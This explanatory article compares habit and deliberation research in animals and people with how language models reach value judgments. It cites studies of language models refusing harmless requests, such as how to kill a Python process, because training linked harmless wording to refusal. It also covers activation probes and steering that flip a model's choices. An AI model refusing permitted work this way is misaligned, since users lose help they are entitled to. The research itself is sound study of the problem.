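# Stored or recomputed values in language models: what brain research on habit and deliberation can and cannot explain

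## The question, and how a language model produces a value judgment

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a large amount of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant, which includes refusing some requests. The model may refuse a harmless request in one wording and grant it in another. One proposed explanation draws on brain research, which distinguishes actions based on values stored from past learning from actions chosen by working out their consequences at the time. It is not yet known whether a language model's judgments divide in a similar way.

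Programmers "kill" a process when they stop a running program. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the form of safety-training examples affects false refusals, a model apologized and refused to answer "How can I kill a Python process?" Suppose the user then asks "How do I stop a Python program that is still running?" and gets the command. This second exchange is hypothetical, but in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) collected about 10,000 prompts in clusters of paraphrases and found models that accepted one phrasing and rejected a similar one. The user wanted the same thing both times, so what differed inside the model?

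### How an answer comes about

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the network's weights, numbers that then stay the same for every user and prompt. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called activations, layer by layer. Activations depend on the text, so the two Python questions produced different activations even though the weights were the same.

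At the last layer the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. T is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and at a temperature of zero the software takes the most probable token. At ordinary settings, two runs of the same prompt can differ at a single token and end in opposite answers. Anonto and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, so random sampling does not explain the contradictions they found.

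Because a language model writes one token at a time, the start of a reply matters a great deal. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that an ordinary chat model's reply begins with "Sorry" or "Sure", so the choice between refusing and complying must fall at the boundary between prompt and reply. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which is working text before the final answer, and the choice could fall before, during or after that text. The network produces the chain of thought like any other text, sampling one token at a time and taking each as input for what follows.

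Refusing is mostly a product of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) put the same Python question to Olmo-3-7B-Base, a model without post-training, and none of eight runs refused. (A suitable cue token could still bring out a refusal, so the capacity was there.) Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write a common training objective as a weighted sum of two losses, where a loss measures how improbable the model makes the desired reply:

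L = α · (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers)

Training adjusts the weights to reduce L. The formula doesn't identify which part of a harmful request calls for refusal, so the model can learn to link the harmless parts to refusal too. To test this, Xue and colleagues took harmful training requests and removed the harm. For example, they changed a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents into a request to open the cabinet and fetch the documents legally and securely. With α at 0.2, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before safety training and 71.4% after it. The refusal rate after training was 70.6% for close paraphrases and 45.4% for versions that dropped several details. The learned link therefore covers more than single words. Even when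 paraphrasing barely changes the average, some individual requests can switch from refused to answered while others switch from answered to refused.

Other kinds of post-training use comparisons between answers, or rewards for whole answers, and these shape what a model favours as well as what it refuses. Researchers study such preferences with two tools that work on activations. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict some quantity from them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had the model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into a score for each task, and fitted

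μ̂ = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations at the end of the task prompt, w is a direction among those activations and b is a constant. On tasks kept out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87.

A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but not that the model's choices depend on it. Steering tests for this dependence by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. When Gilg and colleagues pushed one task's activations along w and the other's against it, the chance that the model picked a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which way they pushed. Pushing by the same amount along a random direction had no effect.

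### Three things "stable internal state" can mean

Claims about a model's values often rely on the idea of a stable internal state. That phrase needs care, because a brain persists between decisions and each one changes it slightly, while a language model computes every answer afresh. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) state that if nobody intervenes inside the network, a reply can depend only on the weights, the text in the current context, and the random draw. A new conversation clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged. Memory features fit this account because they place saved text in the new context.

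One possible meaning of the phrase is a disposition fixed in the weights, a tendency to answer a kind of request in a certain way. The filing-cabinet refusals are an example, and they would persist across new conversations. A disposition need not produce the same answer each time. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) writes the expressed value as v = C(P, E), where P is the latent core left by training, E is the surrounding context and C is the path the reasoning takes. On that view, a model's preference is a probability distribution that shifts with context and reasoning.

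The phrase can also refer to an internal scale of good and bad that the network reuses across contexts. The direction w found by Gilg and colleagues behaves like such a scale. The scale stays the same, but the network computes each reading anew, and the reading depends on the persona, the character the model adopts. With the default assistant persona, the probe scored harmful replies 4.52 units below matched harmless ones. After a prompt to play an evil character, it scored the harmful replies 1.15 units above them.

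A model can also carry a commitment through a single conversation, mostly as plain text. Once it has written that it cannot help, those words are part of the input for every later turn. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that an evaluation can also persist in the cache, which holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recompute them. They had models write short passages about two meaningless "zones", six turns for each, with no steering. They then ran the finished text through the network again, steering the network towards positive or negative feeling only at the turns about one zone. With the steering off, they asked the model which zone it would continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition and only the cache differed, yet the choice shifted with the strength of the steering. The effect was robust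 in five of the seven main models.

Berg and Kaiser showed that a hidden evaluation can govern a later choice, but they had to insert that evaluation themselves. In ordinary use, the same text and weights rebuild the same cache, apart from rounding, so the cache holds nothing that the text and weights do not already determine.

If the user asked the two Python questions in separate conversations, a commitment carried over from one answer to the next cannot explain why the answers differed. The disposition in the weights was the same for both. The wording of each question could have engaged that disposition differently, including by changing where the request fell on any internal scale.

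### Stored and recomputed evaluations

In a language model, the useful distinction between stored and recomputed values is what an evaluation responds to, not whether the model looks the value up or calculates it. Even the most reflexive refusal takes a full pass of arithmetic through every layer, and a long chain of thought may only arrive at a response that training had already fixed.

A stored evaluation is a response that training fixed in a model's weights for a kind of request. It does not depend on working out the consequences in the present case. A recomputed evaluation is a judgment the model works out while answering, using the facts, rules and consequences in the prompt, so it changes when they change.

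If the gentler Python question also said that the program runs a hospital ventilator with a patient attached, a recomputed evaluation should change from helping to warning, even though the request itself still contains no alarming word. A stored evaluation of requests to stop a program would still produce the command. Replacing "kill" with "stop" in the original question changes no facts, so a recomputed evaluation should stay the same, while a stored one may change if training tied it to the word "kill".

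These definitions describe two ends of a range, and an answer may draw on both. Recomputing a value also depends on the weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall safety policies and reason over them in its chain of thought. Such training aims to teach the model a procedure for judging each case, but it could also teach the verdicts themselves.

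A refusal that disappears when the prompt is paraphrased does not prove that the evaluation was stored, either. If the network takes "kill" in its violent sense, it may weigh the consequences correctly based on that misreading, and rewording the prompt will still remove the refusal. Some evidence suggests that recognizing harm and writing a refusal are separate steps. In one multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) located the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts in the middle layers. The change that accompanies a refusal grew into the late layers and was almost at right angles to the harm signal. A mistaken refusal could start at either step and look the same to the user.

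### What depends on the difference

Developers test a model on a sample of prompts and hope that the results hold for prompts they did not try. If the evaluation behind a refusal is stored, the result should carry over to prompts that share whatever feature training tied to refusing, which may be their phrasing. If it is recomputed, the result should hold when the prompt is reworded, but it is weak evidence about cases with new facts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the setting in which a model is deployed shifted its preferences far more than paraphrase, option order or temperature did, especially in choices about harm, self-preservation and fairness between groups. This is a problem for simple tests whether evaluations are stored or recomputed, because a new setting can supply facts that ought to alter a judgment or cue a different stored response. The size of the shift does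 not show which happened.

The difference also affects whether changing a stated rule changes a model's behavior. Companies that build on a model usually guide it with written instructions placed before the conversation. Editing an instruction should change a recomputed evaluation at once, but changing a stored one may require retraining. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of them. Telling it to ignore the trigger word raised compliance to 93.0%, and rephrasing the prompt to avoid the word raised it to 98.7%. Across the four Llama models tested, the instruction raised compliance between a fifth and a half as much as rephrasing did.

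We would expect this if much of the refusal depended on the wording, but the evidence is weak because the instruction repeats the word the model is supposed to ignore and gives no reason why the request is harmless. A fairer test would include a fact or rule relevant to the case.

The arbitration account also holds that some process sets how much stored and recomputed values each contribute to a given answer. In people, according to *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, this process arbitrates between a habit system that needs little computation but is inaccurate and a planning system that is accurate but needs more computation. Language models may arbitrate between values in a similar way, but no published study appears to have tested this hypothesis directly. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) fits an arbitration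 weight, but to the choices of human participants. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's immediate replies with its replies after structured reasoning, but the experimenter decides which mode the model uses, so the comparison cannot reveal a process inside the model that allocates control.

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed the closest experiment, though they have not run it and it concerns compulsive behaviour rather than refusals. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length to earn a reward, then make the reward worthless and see which copy keeps working for it. They warn that behaviour alone would settle little, because a model trained on human writing may reproduce the expected pattern from descriptions of habits in that writing. Silencing the pathway from cue to response inside the network would be more informative, but this is possible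 only if an experimenter can tell the agent's habitual and goal-directed parts apart.

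## Values learned from reward, values worked out at the time, and the tests that separate them

An experimenter can tell habitual and goal-directed control apart only in situations where they lead to different actions. Psychologists have designed several such situations for rats and people. Many psychologists now describe the two kinds of control with methods from reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can use rewards and punishments to choose actions.

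### Two ways to value a lever press

In a standard experiment, a hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray called the magazine, and the rat goes to the tray and eats. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) uses this task to contrast two ways of estimating what a lever press is worth.

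Model-free learning stores one number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the reward minus the old value. The learning rate, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the old value. If a pellet is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the value of pressing rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first pellet, 0.19 after the second and about 0.65 after the tenth. With enough practice it approaches 1. This value summarizes past reward but doesn't record that the reward was food. The method is called "model-free" because the learner has no model of what its actions lead to.

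Model-based evaluation uses two other kinds of knowledge: what each action leads to, and what each outcome is worth now. It combines them at the moment of choice:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its current worth)

In an example adapted from *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, an action has a 40% chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of 10, which adds 4 to the action's value. If an outcome opens up further choices, the calculation continues along each branch, so Daw, Niv and Dayan call it tree search. For the lever, the relevant branch is short, since pressing brings a pellet and going to the tray then brings food.

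Suppose the stored value of pressing has reached 1 and the food then becomes worthless, perhaps because the rat has fallen ill after eating it. The search gives pressing a value of 0 before the rat touches the lever again, because pressing is certain to produce a pellet and the pellet is now worth 0. The stored value stays at 1 until the rat has further experience of pressing. It falls to 1 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.9 after one worthless pellet and to 0.81 after two. It takes seven worthless pellets to bring the value below 0.5 and 22 to bring it below 0.1.

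The lag is longer when the reward comes at the end of a sequence. Temporal-difference learning, a common model-free method, adjusts the value of each step towards the stored value of the next one. On the first trial after the illness, the stored value of going to the tray is still 1, so the lever press produces no prediction error and keeps its full value. The value of the lever press drops to 0.99 on the second trial and 0.97 on the third. After ten trials, the value of going to the tray has fallen to 0.35, but the value of pressing the lever is still 0.74.

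### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation exploits this lag. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, makes the food unattractive by feeding the rat its fill or pairing the food with illness, and then gives the rat the lever again. No food arrives during this final test, so stored values fall equally fast in these rats and in a comparison group whose food kept its value. If the rats whose food was devalued press less from the start, they must be using knowledge of what the lever leads to.

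In the experiments that Daw, Niv and Dayan review, moderately trained rats pressed much less after the food was devalued. Rats trained extensively on one action for one food pressed about as much as the comparison group, as expected if they relied on a stored value. But rats trained just as extensively on two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain for different foods, cut back on the action whose food had lost its value. Extensive training alone is therefore not enough to produce a habit. Going to the tray, the last step before eating, also stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training, though this evidence is weaker because the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats.

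Brain damage changes these results in opposite directions, depending on the region. When researchers damaged the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, or cut its dopamine supply, rats learned the task fairly normally but stayed sensitive to devaluation however long they trained. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, towards the front of the brain, made even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. The rats' pressing would be much harder to interpret without these findings, which are the strongest evidence that rats have two controllers, each able to run behaviour when the other is out of action.

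A rat may keep pressing because its habit is strong or because its planning is weak. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) points out that the test gives the same result either way.

A rat that plans every lever press could also keep pressing after the food has been devalued. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) simulated a learner with no model-free part. It sorted its experiences into contexts and kept a separate record of what leads to what in each one. It had 30 trials of lever training, then a phase that paired the food with illness, and then a lever test. If the illness came in the same setting as the training, the learner pressed less than a control that had met food and illness separately, but if the illness came in a different setting, it pressed as much as the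 control. In that case it had recorded the illness under another context, so it still predicted good food when it evaluated the lever.

Experimenters normally check that devaluation worked by offering the food freely. Garrett and colleagues' simulated learner could also pass this check, turning down the free food while still pressing for more. Researchers had taken that combination as proof that planning did not control the behavior. The imitation habits also appeared after overtraining, as real habits are supposed to. A simulation can't show that rats reason this way, but animal experiments have also found that the effect of devaluation depends on where the illness takes place. An animal that ignores a devaluation may therefore be planning soundly but be wrong about which situation it is in.

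Researchers have struggled to show in people that longer training turns an action into a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts. In a well-known success, Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys to earn two foods, then had them eat one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that food, while people trained for three days kept pressing for it. Three later studies did not find this difference. In two of them, most participants barely adjusted their pressing, and the researchers concluded that one day of training was enough to form a habit.

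Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food, since they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. The team therefore used money instead. During training, pictures of diamonds and gold bars both added to a participant's payment. The team then announced in a message that gold would reduce it. Of 107 participants, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Both groups sharply reduced their pressing for gold, with no reliable difference between them. A statistical analysis grouped 36 people as less responsive, though most of them still adjusted somewhat. These 36 included 24 of the 55 people who trained for one day but only 12 of the 52 who trained for three, the reverse of what habit theory predicts.

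People who found the devalued gold less unpleasant also changed their pressing less. When the team reanalysed the two earlier food studies, they likewise found that people whose liking for the food had dropped less appeared more habitual. Weak devaluation had made some goal-directed actions look like habits. It probably doesn't explain every case, since the correlations were only between about 0.2 and 0.32.

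### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives one result, at the end of training. Researchers can also look at how each reward changes the next choice. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) gives the example of a student who walks to the campus cafeteria and unexpectedly finds a stand with delicious samples from a new café. The next day, a model-based learner would go to the café, while a model-free learner would go back to the cafeteria, because going there had led to the samples.

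Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, built this difference into a task for 17 people. On each of 201 trials, a participant chose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to one screen (say, pink) 70% of the time and to another (say, blue) 30% of the time. Symbol B had the opposite odds. Each screen offered a choice between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly to keep participants learning.

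Suppose every value starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. A participant picks A, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins a reward of 1. A model-free learner raises the value of A to 0.55 and leaves B at 0.5, so it leans towards A. A model-based learner raises the value of the blue screen to 0.55 and works out both options again:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.515

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.535

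It leans towards B, the option that the participant did not choose, because B is the better route to the blue screen. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each kind of trial:

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free control | Model-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeat the first choice | Repeat |
| Unusual screen, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switch | Switch |
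| Unusual screen, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

The participants' choices showed both patterns. They repeated rewarded choices more often overall, as model-free control predicts, but the effect of reward also depended on whether the screen had been the usual one. Daw, Gershman and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture:

value used for the choice = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

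Here w is the arbitration weight, the share of control, from 0 to 1, held by the model-based controller. Its median was 0.39, and the middle half of the participants lay between 0.29 and 0.59. The fit gave each person one weight for the whole session, so the weight describes an average and doesn't show how that person made any one choice. The estimate also depends on the fitting method. When the same team refitted the same choices with a method that pooled information across people, the mean weight was 0.51.

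Daw, Gershman and colleagues scanned participants' brains during the task. They found that prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the same deep structure, reflected both model-free and model-based values. The model-based influence was stronger in people whose choices relied more on planning. Most researchers had assumed that these signals were purely model-free. The results fit poorly with the idea that two separate learning systems interact only when a person chooses an action.

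If model-free learning produces habits, people who rely on it in the two-step task should also keep working for a devalued reward. Gillan and colleagues tested this with 90 people, who played two-step games for gold and silver coins. The experimenters then announced that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would earn nothing. Each choice cost one cent, so continuing to collect them wasted money. People whose earlier choices had been more model-based were better at stopping, but the strength of their model-free learning made no difference. Both tests therefore seem to measure planning, and a low arbitration weight may only mean that someone planned little.

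The task may also be poorly suited to forming habits. Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, object that the link between actions and outcomes keeps changing, whereas habits are supposed to develop through stable repetition. A participant could also produce the pattern in the table's model-free column by following the rule "repeat after a win, switch after a loss", which requires remembering only the last trial. Collins and Cockburn warn that an analysis with only two categories may count such a rule as model-free control.

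### The forced-response test

Human habits may be hard to find because people usually have time to correct them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) looked for hidden habits by controlling how long people had to prepare each response (*Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*). Twenty-two participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar letters. Each person completed two conditions, with different letters in each. In one they practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and in the other they stopped once they had answered each letter correctly five times in a row.

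The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the letters. With no time limit, people needed about 40 trials to master the new arrangement in both conditions, so by this measure four days of practice had not produced a habit.

In the forced-response test that followed, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared at a random moment up to 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds to prepare, people could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key, and with more time they increasingly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, people never pressed the old key more often than chance. Errors with the old key were 25 percentage points more common after long practice than after minimal practice in the first 0.3 seconds in which an accurate response was possible,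 and 7 points more common in the next 0.3 seconds.

Extra time removed most of the errors but never fully removed the effect of practice. Frölich and colleagues report that practice made no difference when people had more than 0.6 seconds to respond, but in the original data people still pressed the old key more often after long practice when they had 0.9 to 1.2 seconds.

Hardwick and colleagues explain the results as a race. The old response is ready first, and the new one replaces it soon after. Anyone who has to act between those two moments presses the old key. Occasionally the replacement fails, which would account for the slow errors. Another 14 people, who practised for 20 days, made even more errors with the old key when rushed. The model could explain this without assuming that their habit was stronger, because practice had made the old response ready sooner, which left a longer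 period in which they could press the old key by mistake.

In this test, the experimenter changes the correct response but not the value of any reward. Devaluation changes what the response is worth, so results from one test may not carry over to the other. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, compared them directly. Two groups completed the same 1,440 training trials over six days. They learned which of two responses to make to each of four pictured buildings, and correct responses earned a picture of either faces or landscapes, depending on the building. Afterwards, 29 people learned that one kind of picture had become worthless and that they should not respond to buildings linked to it. The other 28 learned that two of the buildings now required the opposite response. Both groups then had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

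In the group with changed responses, trained but now incorrect responses fell by about 28 percentage points between the shortest and longest preparation times. In the devaluation group, responses for the worthless picture rose by about 6 points, but much of that rise came from two people who did the opposite of what they were told. Rushed participants also missed more responses even when the reward was still good, which hid some of their slips. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index that compares responding on changed and unchanged trials. With this correction, slips fell with preparation time in both groups, but much less after devaluation (from 0.38 to 0.32) than after the change of response (from 0.50 to 0.10).

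Under time pressure, it may be easier to hold back a response than to replace it with another. Memory also mattered. Over the six days, the devaluation group's score for remembering which building earned which picture fell from 93% to 79%, and people who remembered less tended to distinguish less between good and worthless rewards. A person who has forgotten what an action earns can fail a devaluation test without having a habit. Both groups had the same amount of training, so the experiment does not show whether more practice would produce more slips in either test.

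### Habits that contain no value

The forced-response results are also compatible with habits that involve no stored value. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which holds that rewarded actions become more likely. He also proposed the less famous law of exercise, which holds that people tend to repeat what they have done before, whatever the reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* calls attention to this second law. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, turned it into a computational model in which taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again. The model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation because habit strength never depended on the outcome. It also explains why people often repeat a choice whether or not it was rewarded, as participants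 did in the two-step task.

Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, give a simple formula for such a habit:

habit strength of an action = times it followed the last two actions ÷ times any action followed those two

If someone has pressed S and then X a hundred times, and pressed K next 90 of those times, the habit strength of K after that pair is 0.9, even if pressing K never earned a reward. In one experiment, 60 people unknowingly repeated a sequence of twelve key presses and sometimes had to choose between two keys with different chances of reward. Models in which the habit grew with repetition explained their choices better than models with a fixed habit strength. People also used the habit when it favored the better key and suppressed it when it did not.

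Devaluation tests can't distinguish repetition from stored value, because both predict that a well-practised action will continue after its reward loses value. If someone often performs an action for little reward, however, repetition should strengthen the action while its stored value stays low. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a response independently of how much it was worth. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and the strength of these habits was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. The distinction also matters for language models, because training on example refusals strengthens a response without rewarding it.

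### Are there only two controllers?

Collins and Cockburn doubt that behaviour divides neatly into model-free and model-based control. Planning requires a learner to identify its goal, find a path to it and carry out the plan. If any of these steps fails, the behaviour can look model-free, as it did when Garrett and colleagues' simulated learner used the record for the wrong context.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a rat could pass the devaluation test without planning. Collins and Cockburn mention the successor representation, which stores predictions about where each action eventually leads and learns them gradually from experience, much as a model-free learner acquires values. For the lever, it would store that pressing leads to one pellet. When the pellet becomes worthless, multiplying the stored 1 by the new worth of 0 immediately gives pressing a value of 0, so the rat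 would stop without searching through any steps.

An experimenter could detect this strategy by keeping the food's value unchanged and changing where a later step leads. Suppose the rat is placed beside the tray and discovers that the tray no longer opens. A rat that searches ahead would combine this fact with what it knows about the lever and give pressing a value of 0. A rat that relies on the stored prediction would keep pressing, because that prediction would still link the lever to food until further experience corrected it.

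## How a brain could decide which controller acts

An arbitration weight fitted to a whole session of the two-step task doesn't show what set the balance between the two controllers or what would change it. Several theories try to explain this, but they disagree about what a brain has to track: the uncertainty of each controller's values, each controller's recent mistakes, the reward lost while deliberating, or the effort of planning.

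### Trusting the less uncertain value

Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that each controller attaches an uncertainty to every value it produces. They measure uncertainty as a variance, which is larger when the plausible values are more spread out. The rule for each action is then simple:

value used = model-based value, if its variance is smaller than that of the stored value; otherwise the stored value

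Uncertainty here means the learner's ignorance of an action's value, not randomness in the outcome. If pressing a lever brings a reward half the time and the learner knows those exact odds, the value of pressing it is not uncertain.

In the simulations, both controllers start equally uncertain, but search learns faster. With search, one discovery about the task immediately changes the value of every action that leads to that point. The stored value of pressing the lever moves only towards the stored value of going to the tray, which is also wrong early in training. Practice gradually corrects both stored values. Neither controller ever becomes fully certain, because the learner allows for changes in the world and gives old experience less weight.

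Search has a further source of error. Following every possible future takes too much time and memory, so a real planner has to skip some branches. Daw, Niv and Dayan represent this by adding uncertainty at each step of the search. Reading out a stored value needs no search and adds almost none. With enough training, this difference can hand control to the stored value. The following numbers are invented, with 0.005 added per step and a lever press that lies two steps from the food:

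| Rewarded trials | Stored value | Search: ignorance of the task | Search: error from two steps | Search: total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 | Search |
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.018 | Search |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.014 | Stored value |

Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so after 100 trials search would have a total uncertainty of 0.009 for that action. If the action's stored value had an uncertainty of 0.011, search would keep control. A rat that works for two foods has less recent experience of each action. If that left the stored value of pressing with an uncertainty of 0.020, and ignorance contributed 0.006 to the uncertainty of search, search would have a total of 0.016 and would again keep control. Rats showed the same pattern in the devaluation experiments.

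The switch in the table depends on the assumed search error, without which search would be selected in every row. The simulations reproduce only the general pattern of results that researchers already had, so the theory's new predictions are a better test. One is that people should search less while doing a demanding second task. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes an experiment by Otto and colleagues that fits this prediction. People had to hold two numbers in memory on some trials of the two-step task, and on those trials they showed virtually no model-based control.

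### Keeping score of recent mistakes

Working out a variance for every action is itself demanding, and an expensive arbiter would use up what the brain saves by not planning. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) therefore proposed a cheaper substitute, in which the brain judges each controller by its recent prediction errors. Ding, in a doctoral thesis at Caltech, sets out the formulas. For the model-free controller, the brain keeps a running average of how large the reward prediction errors have been, ignoring whether they were good or bad surprises:

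new average = old average + learning rate × (size of the latest error − old average)

model-free reliability = 1 − (average error ÷ largest error experienced)

The model-based controller predicts which situation will come next, so its errors are of another kind. A state prediction error is 1 minus the probability that the learner had given to the situation that actually followed. The brain counts how many recent errors were close to zero. With errors sorted into only two groups, Ding's formula simplifies to

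model-based reliability = (1 + number of errors near zero) ÷ (2 + number of all errors)

Eight near-zero errors out of ten give a reliability of 0.75, and three out of ten give 0.33.

The arbitration weight then moves gradually. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, give the rule as

change in weight = α × (1 − weight) − β × weight

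α = A ÷ (1 + exp(B × model-free reliability))

Here α is the rate at which control passes to the model-based controller. It falls as model-free reliability rises; A sets its maximum and B sets how steeply it falls. The rate in the opposite direction, β, depends on model-based reliability in a similar way. Suppose α is 0.3, β is 0.1 and the weight starts at 0.4 (invented numbers again). The weight rises to 0.54 after one step and 0.62 after two. If α and β stay constant, it settles at α ÷ (α + β), or 0.75. Lee and colleagues also added a bias towards model-free control when the two reliabilities are equal, to account for the effort of planning.

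The experimenters tested the model with a task in which people made two choices to win coloured coins. In some periods every coin was worth money, while in others only one colour was, and that colour could change, which made stored values unreliable. They also varied how predictably each choice led to the next screen, with odds of either 90 to 10 or 50 to 50. Ding reports that people behaved in a more model-based way when only one colour counted and when the screens were predictable, as the theory requires.

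Lee and colleagues' theory is close to that of Daw, Niv and Dayan, but the two treat known odds differently. A learner who knows for certain that a choice leads to each of two screens half the time still has a state prediction error of 0.5 on every trial. By Lee and colleagues' measure, this learner's planning is always unreliable, while by Daw, Niv and Dayan's measure, there is no uncertainty about the transition. The experiments don't settle which is right. In Kim and colleagues' version, the odds changed every three to seven trials, so participants had little chance to learn them.

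Kim and colleagues used their version to test the effect of making planning harder. Twenty-four people again chose twice per trial, with either two or four options at the second choice. The fitted weight on model-based control rose with four options, although the team had expected the extra options to overload the planner and push people towards model-free control. In the best of the 117 models they compared, going from two options to four doubled α, which in the invented example would raise the final weight from 0.75 to 0.86.

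Unpredictable transitions lowered the weight on planning and largely cancelled the effect of extra options. Kim and colleagues conclude that people plan more as a task gets harder, until it becomes too hard to plan for and they fall back on stored values. The evidence for this fallback is weaker, because the interaction between options and unpredictability was much weaker statistically (p = 0.039) than either effect alone. Extra options also give people less practice with each one, which makes stored values worse and may explain some of the shift towards planning.

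### Deliberating only when it is worth the wait

In both theories so far, the brain needs estimates from both controllers before it can choose between them, so it has already paid for the planning. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, avoid this by asking whether planning is worth starting. Their habitual controller stores a range of plausible values for each action, with a probability for each. Learning an action's true value helps only if it would change the choice:

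gain for the action that now looks best = second-best stored value − true value, if the true value is lower than the second-best; otherwise 0

gain for any other action = true value − best stored value, if the true value is higher than the best; otherwise 0

The brain doesn't know the true value in advance, so it averages the gain over all the plausible values. This average is the value of perfect information. The brain deliberates about an action if

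value of perfect information > average reward per second × seconds of deliberation

Suppose action A has a stored value of 0.6. Action B is probably worth 0.4 but has a 20% chance of being worth 0.9, so its average value is 0.5. Learning B's true value would change the choice one time in five, for a gain of 0.3, so the information is worth 0.06 on average. If deliberating takes a second and the animal normally earns 0.05 per second, it should deliberate. If it normally earns 0.1 per second, it should choose A immediately.

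Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation after 40 and after 240 trials of lever training. At 40 trials, the benefit of better information still outweighed the reward lost by delaying, and the simulated animal changed its behaviour at once. With longer training, the difference between the stored values of the useful and useless actions grew, so better information was unlikely to change the choice, and deliberation stopped after about 100 trials. When devaluation came at 240 trials, the animal kept pressing. But no food arrived during the test, so its average reward fell and it lost less by delaying, until it began to deliberate again. This leads to the unusual prediction that overtrained animals should slow down some time after devaluation.

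The theory also explains why decisions get faster with practice. Rats at a fork in a maze often pause and look both ways before they choose, but they do this less after long training. People take longer to respond when they have more options, but this slowdown disappears once they are well practised. The simulations reproduced both the slowdown and its disappearance, although simulated response times rose linearly with the number of options, while real ones rise logarithmically.

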